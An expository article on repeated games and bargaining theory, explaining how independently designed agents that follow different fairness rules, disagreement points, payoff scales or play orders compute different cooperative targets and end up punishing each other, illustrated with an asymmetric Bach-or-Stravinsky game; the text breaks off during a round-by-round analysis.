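# Miscoordination when independently designed agents compute different cooperative targets

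## Repeated games, fairness rules and enforcement by punishment

When two parties interact repeatedly, they can usually cooperate in several ways that divide the gains differently. The designer of an artificial agent for such a setting must choose, explicitly or implicitly, which division the agent should aim for, and usually how it should punish a partner that doesn't go along. Two designers working independently can make different choices. Each agent may then treat the other as breaking the deal and punish it, which can leave both with less than either division would have given them. The problem draws on the theories of repeated games and bargaining, which date from the mid-twentieth century. Machine-learning researchers took it up when they began studying how separately trained agents interact.

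In a simple example, two firms sell parts that only work together. Each firm has an agent that picks a technical standard for the coming week, B or S, without seeing the other's pick. If both pick B, firm 1 earns 4 and firm 2 earns 1. If both pick S, each earns 2. If the picks differ, the parts don't fit and neither firm earns anything. The agents pick again each week, and neither firm knows when the arrangement will end.

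| | Firm 2 picks B | Firm 2 picks S |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 picks B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm 1 picks S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The letters stand for Bach and Stravinsky, after a textbook story about two people who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses this asymmetric version as a minimal case in which agents can fail to reach a bargain purely because they follow different ideas of fairness. The examples from here on use this game, with firm 1 as player 1 and firm 2 as player 2.

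### What the players can reach and what they can guarantee

In a repeated game, the same players play one game, called the stage game, round after round, and each sees what the other did in earlier rounds. A strategy specifies, for every possible history, which action to take next or the probability of taking each action. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Payoffs below are long-run averages per round, with player 1's listed first.

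The players can reach any weighted average of (4,1), (2,2) and (0,0) by mixing outcomes over time, so the feasible payoff pairs fill the triangle with those corners. For instance, they average (3, 1.5) if they play (B,B) in odd weeks and (S,S) in even weeks. The edge from (2,2) to (4,1) is the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible pairs at which neither player can gain without the other losing. On that edge u1 + 2·u2 = 6, with u1 between 2 and 4, so player 2 loses half a unit for each unit player 1 gains.

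A player's security value is the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. Suppose player 1 picks B with probability p. Its average payoff is 4p if player 2 picks B and 2(1 − p) if player 2 picks S. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. Solving 4p = 2(1 − p) gives p = 1/3 and a guaranteed payoff of 4/3. If player 2 picks B with probability q, its average payoffs are q when player 1 picks B and 2(1 − q) when player 1 picks S. These are equal at q = 2/3, which guarantees player 2 a payoff of 2/3.

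Each player's security value is also the lowest average payoff the other player can hold it to. If player 2 picks B at random one week in three, player 1 averages 4/3 from either B or S, so no strategy earns it more. Player 1 can likewise hold player 2 to 2/3 by picking B at random two weeks in three. A strategy that holds the other player to its security value is an attack strategy. Every point on the frontier gives both players more than their security values, since player 1 gets at least 2 there and player 2 gets at least 1.

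### The folk theorem and its many equilibria

The central result about repeated games is the folk theorem. Andersen and Conitzer (2013), in *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games*, state it for average payoffs: if a payoff pair is feasible and gives each player at least its security value, then some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game achieves it.

The proof is easiest to follow on a pair of average payoffs that nobody would sensibly aim for, because there the threat is needed to stop the players from deviating. Consider the four-week cycle (B,B), (S,S), (S,S), (B,S), which averages (2, 1.25). In the fourth week both players earn nothing, though player 1 could earn 2 by switching to S, or player 2 could earn 1 by switching to B. Suppose each player's strategy is to follow the cycle and, if the other ever leaves it, to attack that player forever. Player 1 can still gain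 2 once by deviating, but after that it averages at most 4/3 instead of 2, and over an unlimited number of weeks a single gain adds nothing to the average. Player 2's average would likewise fall from 1.25 to 2/3. So neither leaves the cycle, and neither has to carry out the threat. The same argument works for any such cycle, so it covers every feasible pair above the security values.

The threat of punishment matters less on the frontier of the running game, because (B,B) and (S,S) are each equilibria of the single round. A player that departs from a path made only of those two gets 0 that week. Stastny and colleagues give an example of a norm for this game in which both players always choose B and respond to a departure by continuing to choose B. Punishment still lowers the payoff from holding out. Suppose the path alternates between (B,B) and (S,S), and player 2 insists on S every week.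 If player 1 keeps alternating, player 2 gets 2 every second week, an average of 1. If player 1 punishes player 2 instead, player 2 averages 2/3.

A player may not carry out a threat that would also hurt them. Game theorists therefore use a stricter notion, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires that following the plan be worthwhile after every history, including those in which someone has already cheated. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) restates the standard construction, called the grim trigger. After a departure, the players switch permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, where by definition no player can gain by deviating alone. In the running game, the two attack strategies, in which player 1 picks B two weeks in three and player 2 picks B one week in three, also happen to form a Nash equilibrium of the single round, with payoffs (4/3, 2/3), so the harshest available threat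 is credible.

*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) states the theorem's converse, that every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold it to. In the running example, the equilibrium payoffs are therefore exactly the part of the triangle above and to the right of (4/3, 2/3), including the corner and edges. In *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013) summarize the result as "everything is possible", provided the players are patient enough.

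When players value later rounds less than earlier ones, the threat of punishment sustains cooperation only if they are patient enough, but the patience required can be modest. In Burkov and Chaib-draa's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, defecting against a cooperator gives 3, and mutual defection gives 0. Grim trigger is then an equilibrium as long as each round counts for at least a third as much as the one before.

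Stricter definitions of equilibrium do not single out a point either. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) requires the same pair of strategies to remain optimal for all sufficiently patient players, and still obtains a folk theorem, with a suitably adjusted floor, when players observe each other's actions perfectly. Requiring efficiency removes the wasteful cycles but leaves the whole edge from (2,2) to (4,1), which contains infinitely many payoff pairs. Along that edge, one player can gain only if the other loses.

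### Turning the theorem into an agent

*A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) turns the folk theorem into a procedure that takes the payoffs of any two-player game and returns a pair of equilibrium strategies, each of which can run as a finite-state machine.

In the running game, such a procedure first finds the attack strategies and the floors, 4/3 and 2/3. It then picks a target, which is the payoff pair to bring about, such as (3, 1.5). Next it finds a path, a sequence of joint actions whose average payoffs equal the target, here (B,B) and (S,S) in turn. Finally, it attaches punishments to the path. These can be temporary, as long as they last long enough to wipe out whatever the offender gained. In the construction that Burkov and Chaib-draa describe, the cooperative states form a loop, and a departure sends the machine through a fixed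 number of punishment states before it returns to the start of the loop.

The wasteful four-week cycle illustrates how long punishment might need to last. Suppose four weeks of attack follow each departure. If player 1 cheats in every fourth week, it earns 4, 2, 2 and 2, then 4/3 in each of the four weeks of punishment. That averages about 1.92, compared with 2 if it had kept to the cycle. Player 2, cheating in the same way, averages about 1.08 instead of 1.25. Andersen and Conitzer note that punishment need not be as severe as possible either. It only has to be harsh enough to make cheating unprofitable, and they used that observation to build a faster algorithm.

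Three of the four steps are calculations. The designer computes the attack strategies from the payoffs, a path from the target (there are several possible paths), and the length of the punishment from the path. The remaining step is choosing the target, and the folk theorem gives no guidance on that beyond the floors. The designer therefore needs a fairness rule, meaning any rule that picks an efficient payoff pair from a game.

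Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, made that choice explicitly. They extended the procedure to games in which each round consists of many moves, such as two players crossing a grid towards goals while getting in each other's way. They called the abundance of equilibria a conceptual drawback of the folk theorem and chose the egalitarian point, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' advantages. A player's advantage is its payoff minus its security value. The pair of security values serves as the disagreement point, which in a fairness rule represents the players' payoffs if they make no deal.

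Their algorithm draws a line from the disagreement point along which both players gain equally, and finds where that line leaves the feasible region. If that point lies between two outcomes, the players alternate between them in the proportion that achieves it. If the line misses the frontier, the algorithm takes the frontier's nearer end. Threats of attack then deter the players from deviating. Munoz de Cote and Littman remarked that points other than this egalitarian one can also be justified, such as the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point.

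In Munoz de Cote and Littman's test games, the choice of cooperative solution matters little in some cases and a lot in others. In a grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, their egalitarian algorithm gave each player 88.8, compared with 46.5 from purely defensive play, so probably neither player would object. In another grid, where the players had unequal starting positions, the egalitarian algorithm gave each player 37.2. A method that looks for correlated equilibria (equilibria in which the players can coordinate their random choices) gave one player 32.1 and the other 42.1. Munoz de Cote and Littman confirmed that this second solution was a Nash equilibrium too. The two algorithms therefore found different stable ways of cooperating in the same game, and each player would prefer a different one.

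Designers can use this approach without solving the game by hand. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché built agents that learn to maximise a welfare function, which scores payoff pairs by how good they are for the players overall. The agents punish a counterpart that deviates. The welfare function serves as the fairness rule, and someone still has to choose it.

### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma hides the problem

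Research on cooperation between learning agents has relied heavily on games in which this choice does no harm. The classic example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, uses a version in which both players get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

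The folk theorem applies here too. If the players cooperate for three rounds and in the fourth player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates, they average (−0.75, −1.5). That pair is efficient, both players are above their security value of −2, and punishment can sustain it. But hardly anyone would propose it, because the game is symmetric and mutual cooperation sits at a corner of the frontier, where moving away in either direction makes one player lose twice what the other gains. All four fairness rules that the draft compares select mutual cooperation. Two designers with quite different convictions about fairness will therefore build agents with the same target, and an experiment that pairs those agents will not reveal any miscoordination. The same is true of the Coin Game, a common test for learning agents in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid and cooperation means that each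 takes only its own colour.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues sorted cooperation problems by what the players disagree about, to find games in which fairness rules select different outcomes. They started with the coordination problem, a game with several efficient equilibria, where the outcome is inefficient if players act on different ones.

In pure coordination, the players have identical interests. Each gets 1 if they match on either B or S, and nothing otherwise. They can still fail to match, but neither cares which option they match on, so an agent can safely go along with whatever its partner seems to be doing. According to the working draft, this habit becomes a liability once interests conflict, because a partner that insists on its favourite outcome will get it.

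A bargaining problem is a coordination problem in which the players prefer different efficient equilibria. It is symmetric if, whenever the players can reach the payoffs (a, b), they can also reach (b, a). The ordinary Bach or Stravinsky game, which pays (3, 2) for one match and (2, 3) for the other, is symmetric. If the players choose between the matches with a fair coin that both can see, each gets 2.5 on average, and it is hard to argue for any other outcome. Stastny and colleagues state that every impartial welfare function, one that ignores which player is which, selects the coin. This is slightly too strong, because payoffs total 5 everywhere on this frontier and a rule that only adds them up ranks all its points equally, though no impartial rule ranks another outcome above the coin.

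The running game is an asymmetric bargaining problem, so the symmetry argument does not apply. Impartial rules can still exclude some equilibria in asymmetric games. Stastny and colleagues give an example with the efficient equilibria (15,10) and (1,11). No impartial rule would choose the second, because it has the lower total, the greater inequality and the poorer worst-off player. In the running game, however, different impartial rules select different outcomes, and a reasonable person could defend each rule. The total payoff is largest at (B,B), the worse-off player does best at (S,S), and the product of the payoffs is largest halfway between them.

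Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for situations in which designers have built agents to follow incompatible fairness rules. The rules must be incompatible in the specific game being played. An agent that favors equality and one that favors the greatest total have no normative disagreement in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they have a serious one in the running example.

### One strategy per designer

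A Nash equilibrium is a property of a pair of strategies. The folk theorem establishes that suitable pairs exist, and Littman and Stone's algorithm returns one, but each firm deploys only one agent. Burkov and Chaib-draa list two practical questions that the folk theorems leave open: whether a given collection of strategies forms an equilibrium, and how to construct one player's strategy so that it does. The second question can't be answered without knowing something about the other player's strategy.

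An agent can make an offer by itself. Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, described one called Godfather. It picks a pair of actions that would give both players more than their security values, and plays its own half. It continues as long as the other player does the same, and plays its attack strategy after any round in which the other player does not. Godfather is an early example of what can be called an enforcer, an agent that follows the path to its own target and responds to departures with an attack strategy.

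Godfather did well in Littman and Stone's experiments. Against a learning agent that could remember its own previous action, it averaged 2.95 in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the game of chicken, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3. But its partners were learners, which adapt to whatever they meet. And in each of the four games Littman and Stone used, mutual cooperation is the only pair of actions that gives both players more than their security values, so Godfather never had to choose between targets. In the running game, both (B,B) and (S,S) meet this condition, and Godfather's definition does not specify which to demand.

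In *Efficient learning equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) argued that nobody has reason to expect different designers to use the same learning algorithm, and that choosing an algorithm is itself a move in a game against the other designers. They therefore required the algorithms themselves to be in equilibrium, so that whatever the payoffs turn out to be, no designer gains by deploying a different algorithm while the others keep theirs.

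Brafman and Tennenholtz's construction begins with exploration. In a game with two actions, player 1 plays B, B, S, S while player 2 plays B, S, B, S, so after four rounds both have seen every payoff. The players then compute a Nash equilibrium, play it, and punish anyone who deviates. The running game has three equilibria: (B,B), (S,S), and a mixed equilibrium with expected payoffs (4/3, 2/3). Two copies of the same program will choose the same equilibrium, but programs from different firms may not if they break ties differently, even if they otherwise follow the published procedure. The guarantee against deviation assumes that the designers already share a solution. Brafman and Tennenholtz observed that a Nash equilibrium, though stable, need not be the "right" behaviour when a game has many of them.

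Even a shared target would not be enough. Two agents can agree on (3, 1.5) and on reaching it by alternation, yet one may start with B and the other with S. They then mismatch every week and earn nothing until one of them shifts its sequence by a week. This pure coordination problem is much easier to fix than the bargaining problem it sits within, because neither agent cares which of them shifts.

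A difference in targets is harder to repair because each agent arrives already committed. The working draft by Stastny and colleagues compares such agents to a buyer's representative in the economist Thomas Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining. The representative can pay at most $16,000 for a house, and the board that set the limit will not meet again for months. If the seller learns this, the buyer gets the house at that price, unless the seller has already committed to $19,000. Then there is no sale, even though both might have preferred a price in between. A trained agent's policy contains a similar limit, often without anyone having explicitly set one. In the draft's model, the principals (the people or firms for whom the agents act) deploy their policies simultaneously and without communicating.

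Suppose firm 1's designer looked at the total payoff and built an agent that enforces (4,1), while firm 2's designer looked at the worse-off party's payoff and built an agent that enforces (2,2). Each designer can prove that their agent's strategy is part of an equilibrium. In the first week, firm 1's agent plays B and firm 2's agent plays S. Both firms earn 0, and each agent records the other's move as a deviation.

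## How two agents compute different targets for the same game

The agents that enforce (4,1) and (2,2) disagree because their designers had different ideas of fairness. But to turn a fairness rule into a target, a designer also has to decide what the payoffs are, what units to measure them in, and what each firm would earn without a deal. Because the target is an average, the designer also has to choose an order of play that delivers it. Two competent designers who use the same rule can still diverge at any of these steps.

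### The fairness rule

Bargaining theory reduces a negotiation to the payoff pairs that the players can reach and a disagreement point, (d1, d2). A fairness rule takes these and returns one payoff pair, (u1, u2). *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) surveys the main rules, including the four below. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also uses each player's aspiration payoff, which is the most that player could get from a deal that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. In the running game, the aspiration payoffs are a1 = 4 and a2 = 2.

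| Rule | What the rule maximizes | Target if the disagreement point is (0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | the smaller of u1 − d1 and u2 − d2 | (2, 2) |
| Nash | (u1 − d1) × (u2 − d2) | (3, 1.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the smaller of (u1 − d1)/(a1 − d1) and (u2 − d2)/(a2 − d2) | (3, 1.5) |
| Utilitarian | u1 + u2 | (4, 1) |

All four targets lie on the frontier, where u1 + 2·u2 = 6. The egalitarian rule requires equal gains, so its target is (2,2). The Nash rule maximizes the product of the gains, (6 − 2·u2)·u2, which is 4.5 at (3,1.5) and 4 at either end of the frontier. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both players the same fraction of the most they could get, so u1/4 = u2/2, and each gets three quarters of its maximum, also at (3,1.5). The utilitarian rule maximizes the sum of the gains, which is 5 at (B,B) and 4 at (S,S), so its target is (B,B).

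The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules are based on different ideas but give the same target in this game, so two designers who each chose one of them would have no conflict. They might have one if the game were slightly different. For example, if player 1's payoff at (B,B) were 5 instead of 4, the Nash target would be (4, 1.33) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky target would be (3.64, 1.45).

Theorists compare rules by their axioms, which are properties that a good rule should arguably have. Two are fairly uncontroversial. Pareto optimality requires an efficient outcome, and symmetry requires equal payoffs whenever swapping the players would leave the problem unchanged. Three others cause the trouble:

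- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of one player's payoffs should not change the actual deal.
- Contraction independence, also called independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals become unavailable but the chosen one does not, the choice should stand.
- Individual monotonicity: if more deals become possible and the other player's aspiration payoff stays the same, a player should not end up with less.

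John Nash proved in 1950 that his rule is the only one that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and contraction independence. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proved in 1975 that theirs is the only one that satisfies the first three axioms and individual monotonicity. Since the two rules differ in some games, no rule can satisfy all five axioms.

Small changes to the running game show what each rule gives up. The disagreement point is still (0,0).

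| Change to the game | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) | (3, 1.5) | (4, 1) |
| The firms can play (B,B) in at most three weeks out of four | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) | (2.8, 1.6) | (3.5, 1.25) |
| (B,B) pays player 2 1.2 instead of 1 | (2, 2) | (3.5, 1.4) | (3.11, 1.56) | (4, 1.2) |
| (B,B) pays player 1 5 instead of 4 | (2, 2) | (4, 1.33) | (3.64, 1.45) | (5, 1) |

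The limit on (B,B) rules out only deals that neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky designer wanted. The Nash target stays the same, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky target becomes worse for player 1 because the best payoff player 1 could hope for has fallen from 4 to 3.5. Someone who cares about contraction independence will think that player 1 loses because of the removal of an option nobody was going to use. A defender of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can answer that player 1's prospects got worse and that a fair deal should reflect this.

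In the next row, the Nash rule looks odd instead. The only change is that player 2's payoff at (B,B) is higher, yet the payoff player 2 gets under the rule falls from 1.5 to 1.4. This happens because player 2 now gives up less each time the players move towards (B,B), so the Nash product is largest closer to (B,B).

The last row is a problem for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule as well. Stastny and colleagues list the rule as satisfying resource monotonicity, which means that raising a payoff never makes any player worse off. But in this row, player 1's payoff from (B,B) rises and player 2's payoff under the rule drops from 1.5 to 1.45. Kıbrıs states more precisely that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies only the individual version of monotonicity, while the egalitarian rule satisfies the strong version. But the egalitarian rule violates scale invariance, and in general it guarantees only weak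 Pareto optimality, which means that no other deal makes both players better off.

The utilitarian rule satisfies contraction independence but not scale invariance or monotonicity. It also ignores the disagreement point, so it can choose a payoff that one player would refuse. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2019) gives a game in which each player can guarantee itself 0.3 (its security value), but the outcome with the largest total payoff gives the first player only 0.1. By the folk theorem, no threat can sustain that target, so a utilitarian designer has to restrict the rule to payoffs above the security values.

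Other rules exist besides these four. Kıbrıs describes rules that choose the feasible pair closest to the aspiration payoffs. With ordinary straight-line distance, such a rule selects (3.6, 1.2) in the running game. Weighted Nash rules apply an exponent to each player's gain to represent its bargaining power. If player 1's weight is p and player 2's is 1 − p, the target is (6p, 3 − 3p). As p goes from one third to two thirds, the target moves along the whole frontier from (2,2) to (4,1), although only p = 1/2 is impartial. All of these rules depend only on payoffs, which critics count against them. If firm 1 deserves more because it paid to develop standard B, for example, none of the rules accounts for that.

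Designers can defend quite different choices. Tossou and colleagues chose the egalitarian rule partly for its monotonicity and its link to John Rawls's theory of justice. One argument for the Nash rule is that very patient players who take turns making offers reach its solution, though the two firms' agents in the running game never make offers. In their 2021 draft, Stastny and colleagues used a utilitarian and an inequality-averse welfare function because standard reinforcement learning could maximize them, and did not claim that either had a strong moral case.

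A designer might not choose a rule at all. The same draft trained 40 pairs of agents on the running game with LOLA, an algorithm in which each learner accounts for how its own behaviour changes what the other learns. Most pairs settled near (4,1), (3,1.5) or (2,2), and which one they reached depended only on chance in training.

Even designers who solve the game exactly face this choice. Shedlezki and Agmon (2026), in *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, study two travellers who can save time by passing certain points together. Their algorithm finds all the equilibria worth considering, and they turn to bargaining theory for ways to select one.

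### The disagreement point

Suppose both designers choose the egalitarian rule. They still have to decide what payoffs the players get without a deal, and the running game offers two natural answers. One is (0,0), because both players get 0 every week if player 1 insists on B and player 2 insists on S. The other is the players' security values, the payoffs each can guarantee itself, which are above 0. Munoz de Cote and Littman used the security values because no rational player would agree to less.

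With (0,0) as the fallback, the egalitarian target is (2,2). With the security values (4/3, 2/3) as the fallback, equal gains require u1 − 4/3 = u2 − 2/3. Together with u1 + 2·u2 = 6, this gives (22/9, 16/9), or about (2.44, 1.78), and each player gains 10/9. Player 1 does better because it has the stronger fallback. To reach this target, the players choose (B,B) in two weeks out of nine and (S,S) in the other seven. An agent that aims for (2,2) plays S every week, so even in the best case the two agents mismatch in two weeks out of nine.

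By coincidence, moving the disagreement point from (0,0) to (4/3, 2/3) does not change the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky target in this game. Player 1's security value is exactly twice player 2's, and player 1's payoff at the target (3) is also twice player 2's (1.5), so the disagreement point moves straight towards the target.

The coincidence depends on the fallback. Suppose firm 1 has another customer who would pay it 1 a week if the partnership ended, while firm 2 has nobody. The disagreement point is then (1,0), and all four rules give different targets: the egalitarian target becomes (2.67, 1.67), the Kalai–Smorodinsky target (3.14, 1.43) and the Nash target (3.5, 1.25), while the utilitarian target stays at (4,1). If firm 2's designer doesn't know about the other customer, even two Nash agents will compute different targets.

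### The scale of the payoffs

In bargaining theory, payoffs are numbers that represent each player's preferences, and infinitely many sets of numbers can represent the same preferences. For example, doubling all of player 2's payoffs doesn't change what player 2 would choose. This makes it less obvious how to compare the two players' payoffs than if they were sums of money.

Doubling player 2's payoffs changes the egalitarian agent's target. (B,B) now pays (4,2) and (S,S) pays (2,4), so the players get equal gains of (3,3) by alternating between the two. In the original units that is (3, 1.5), whereas the egalitarian target before the doubling was always playing (S,S). The Nash target is the alternating outcome both before and after, because doubling one player's payoffs doubles every product of the players' gains. The utilitarian rule no longer has a unique target, since every point on the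 frontier totals 6.

If player 2's payoffs are four times as large as in the original game, the egalitarian and utilitarian agents swap targets. (B,B) now gives (4,4) and (S,S) gives (2,8), so the egalitarian agent plays B for the more equal payoffs and the utilitarian agent plays S for the larger total.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules are scale-invariant, so a change of units doesn't affect their results, but two agents can still compute different targets if they disagree about how much a player dislikes risk or how quickly extra earnings lose their value. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which a risk-neutral agent splits a pie with an agent whose utility is the square root of its share. The risk-neutral agent gets 67% under the Nash rule and 62% under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Under both rules, a player does better the more risk-averse its opponent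 is.

The same assumption has a larger effect in the running game. Suppose firm 2 values each week's earnings at their square root, perhaps because it is small and needs the first unit of earnings more than later ones. Then (B,B) is worth 1 to firm 2 and (S,S) is worth 1.41. The Nash target becomes (B,B) every week, because the product of the two firms' values is 4 there, compared with 3.62 for alternation. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the players choose (B,B) in about 63% of weeks. A designer who didn't know how firm 2 values its earnings would compute alternation as the target under both rules.

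Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, tested what happens when learning agents compare payoffs that are on different scales. In one environment, a version of the Coin Game, one agent earned 1.5 per coin and lost 3 whenever the other agent took one of its coins. The other agent earned 0.5 and lost 1. In the second environment, Harvest, ten agents collect apples, which grow back only if other apples remain nearby. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps. Five agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5.

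The researchers revised two existing ways of making agents care about fairness. Inequity aversion reduces an agent's reward when its recent earnings are lower or higher than the others'. Social value orientation penalizes an agent when the ratio between its own and the others' earnings differs from a chosen value, here equality. The revised versions first rescale each agent's recent earnings so that 0 is the lowest level that agent has reached so far and 1 is the highest. They also give each type of agent its own fairness weight, and let agents learn about others only from those they can see.

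In the asymmetric Coin Game, agents with no fairness term took every coin they could and averaged a return of about zero. The original form of inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but the agents still had trouble cooperating, especially the better-rewarded one. With the revised version, both agents learned to take only their own coins.

Raw equality was more harmful in Harvest. Under inequity aversion, the low-paid agents received such heavy penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, leaving the apples to the high-paid agents. Under social value orientation, both groups fired equally often, but the high-paid agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that the low-paid agents were targeting them, since removing a richer agent narrows the gap. The difference in time out of the game disappeared with the revised version.

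Demir and colleagues averaged these results over ten training runs. They had also searched for good settings for the original methods and checked them in symmetric versions of both games, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the failures. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from rescaling the payoffs, because the revised methods changed three things at once and the new weights multiplied the inequity penalties by 4 to 13.5 in the Coin Game.

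All the agents in a given run also used the same method, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent using the old method plays one using the new method. They would have different targets in the running game, where player 1's payoffs range from 0 to 4 and player 2's from 0 to 2. An agent that equalizes positions within those ranges aims for (3, 1.5), while an agent that equalizes raw payoffs aims for (2, 2). If only one designer adopts the improved method, the agents will have a conflict that two agents using the old method would not have had.

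Agents can also equalize the quantity of a resource each receives, rather than their payoffs. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) examined language models negotiating over shared resources that they needed for different projects. Both agents asked for the same quantity of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, although unequal shares would often have served both better. Of those rounds, 48.8% had a suboptimal outcome, though this alone does not show that the equal split caused it. The rate of equal requests ranged from 10.7% of rounds for GPT-5 Mini to 15.9% for Sonnet 4.5.

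### The path to the target

Agents that share the target (3, 1.5) can still alternate out of step, and the problem grows when the target is more complicated. To reach a point on the frontier, agents must play only (B,B) and (S,S), in proportions fixed by the target but in any order. For (22/9, 16/9), the designer has to choose which two weeks of a nine-week cycle will be (B,B), and there are 36 ways to choose them.

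If two designers choose at random, they pick the same cycle once in 36 times. In 21 of the 36 cases, their (B,B) weeks do not overlap, so the agents mismatch in four weeks out of every nine. If neither agent reacts, each averages 10/9, which is less than player 1 could have guaranteed itself without cooperation, even though both agents have the same target.

Tossou and colleagues' agents keep a count of past play and choose the joint action that is furthest below its intended share, instead of following a fixed cycle. This works when both agents run the same program, but an agent that follows a fixed cycle will coordinate with one of these agents only by luck.

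The order matters unless the players care only about long-run averages. If each week counts for 90% as much as the one before, alternation is worth 3.05 a week to player 1 when it starts with (B,B) and 2.95 when it starts with (S,S). Player 2 prefers to start with (S,S). The players' interests therefore conflict slightly over the order, though much less is at stake than in the choice of a target.

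### The model of the game

The discussion so far assumes that both designers know all the payoffs. Stastny and colleagues also assume this in their experiments, and one of their algorithms requires access to the other player's rewards both during training and after deployment. They call the assumption a limitation because separate developers may not train their agents in identical simulators, and people have reasons not to reveal their preferences honestly.

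An error about one payoff can give two agents different targets even when they follow the same rule. Suppose firm 1's designer believes that firm 2 earns 1.5 a week from (S,S), when it really earns 2. The Nash rule then gives firm 1's agent a target of (B,B) every week. Firm 2's designer also applies the Nash rule, but knows the true payoff and gets alternation. Each agent is correct by its own model, yet they clash every second week. This error would not change the target under the egalitarian rule, which is (S,S) with either figure.

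Even a tiny error can lead to different targets. Suppose player 2's true payoff from (S,S) is 3, so that both matches total 5. A utilitarian designer who estimates that payoff at 2.9 will choose (B,B), and one who estimates it at 3.1 will choose (S,S).

Tossou and colleagues found a similar problem with the egalitarian rule. Their agents start without knowing the payoffs and must estimate them from noisy results. The same data can be consistent with two games, one with an egalitarian outcome slightly above (0.5, 0.5) and the other with (0.5, 1). An arbitrarily small error about the payoffs can therefore reduce one player's payoff by half a unit per round. This slows learning. The total shortfall compared with an agent that knew the game from the start must grow at least in proportion to the number of rounds to the power 2/3, whereas for a single learner it typically grows with the square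 root of the number of rounds. Their agents see each other's rewards as they play and so work from the same record, which designers who train separately do not have.

Asking the other side for its payoffs may not help, because the answer affects the target and the other side may gain by misreporting. Under the egalitarian rule with disagreement point (0,0), firm 1 would gain by reporting half its true earnings. The target would move from (S,S) to alternation, and firm 1's true average earnings would rise from 2 to 3. Under the utilitarian rule, firm 2 could move the target from (B,B) to (S,S) by claiming three times its true earnings.

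Neither trick works against the Nash rule, but a player can still gain by misstating its attitude to risk. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the tariff the country will charge on European imports, and the country wants a high one. If both declare themselves risk-neutral, the Nash rule sets the tariff at 50%. If the country instead admits to being risk-averse, with a square-root utility, the tariff drops to 33%. Each side does best to declare itself risk-neutral, whatever the other declares.

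### Games in which the impartial rules agree

In a symmetric game, most of these choices don't affect the target. In the ordinary Bach or Stravinsky game, with payoffs of (3,2) and (2,3) for the two matches, Pareto optimality and symmetry are enough to single out the shared fair coin, which is also consistent with the utilitarian rule. The security values are 1.2 each, so using them as the disagreement point gives the same target as using (0,0). With a shared coin, the agents also don't need to agree on which match to play first, provided that both designers assign heads to the same match.

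Without a shared coin, players who meet repeatedly can alternate, but they have to agree on whose favourite comes first. If they meet only once, the one equilibrium that treats them alike is for each to choose its favourite 60% of the time, and each then averages a payoff of just 1.2.

Symmetry also requires both players to have the same fallback and both designers to use the same units. If the designers count player 2's payoffs double, the payoffs for the two matches become (3,4) and (2,6). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still choose the fair coin, but the egalitarian rule chooses the first match every time and the utilitarian rule chooses the second.

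## What happens round by round when two enforcers meet

Suppose firm 1's designer chose the Nash rule and firm 2's designer chose the egalitarian rule, both with (0,0) as the disagreement point. Firm 1's agent aims for (3, 1.5), so it alternates between B and S, starting with B. Firm 2's agent aims for (2, 2) and plays S every week. After each week, each agent compares the other's move with the one in its own path. If they differ, it switches permanently to its attack strategy. *Repeated games*, a set of Duke University lecture slides, describes this design.

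Week 1 goes as it did for the agents that enforce (4,1) and (2,2). The moves are B and S, both firms earn nothing, and each agent records a deviation by the other. From week 2 on, both agents attack. Firm 1's agent picks B with probability 2/3, and firm 2's agent picks B with probability 1/3.

| Outcome in a week of mutual attack | Probability | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| (B,B) | 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 | 4, 1 |
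| (S,S) | 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 | 2, 2 |
| (B,S) | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | 0, 0 |
| (S,B) | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | 0, 0 |

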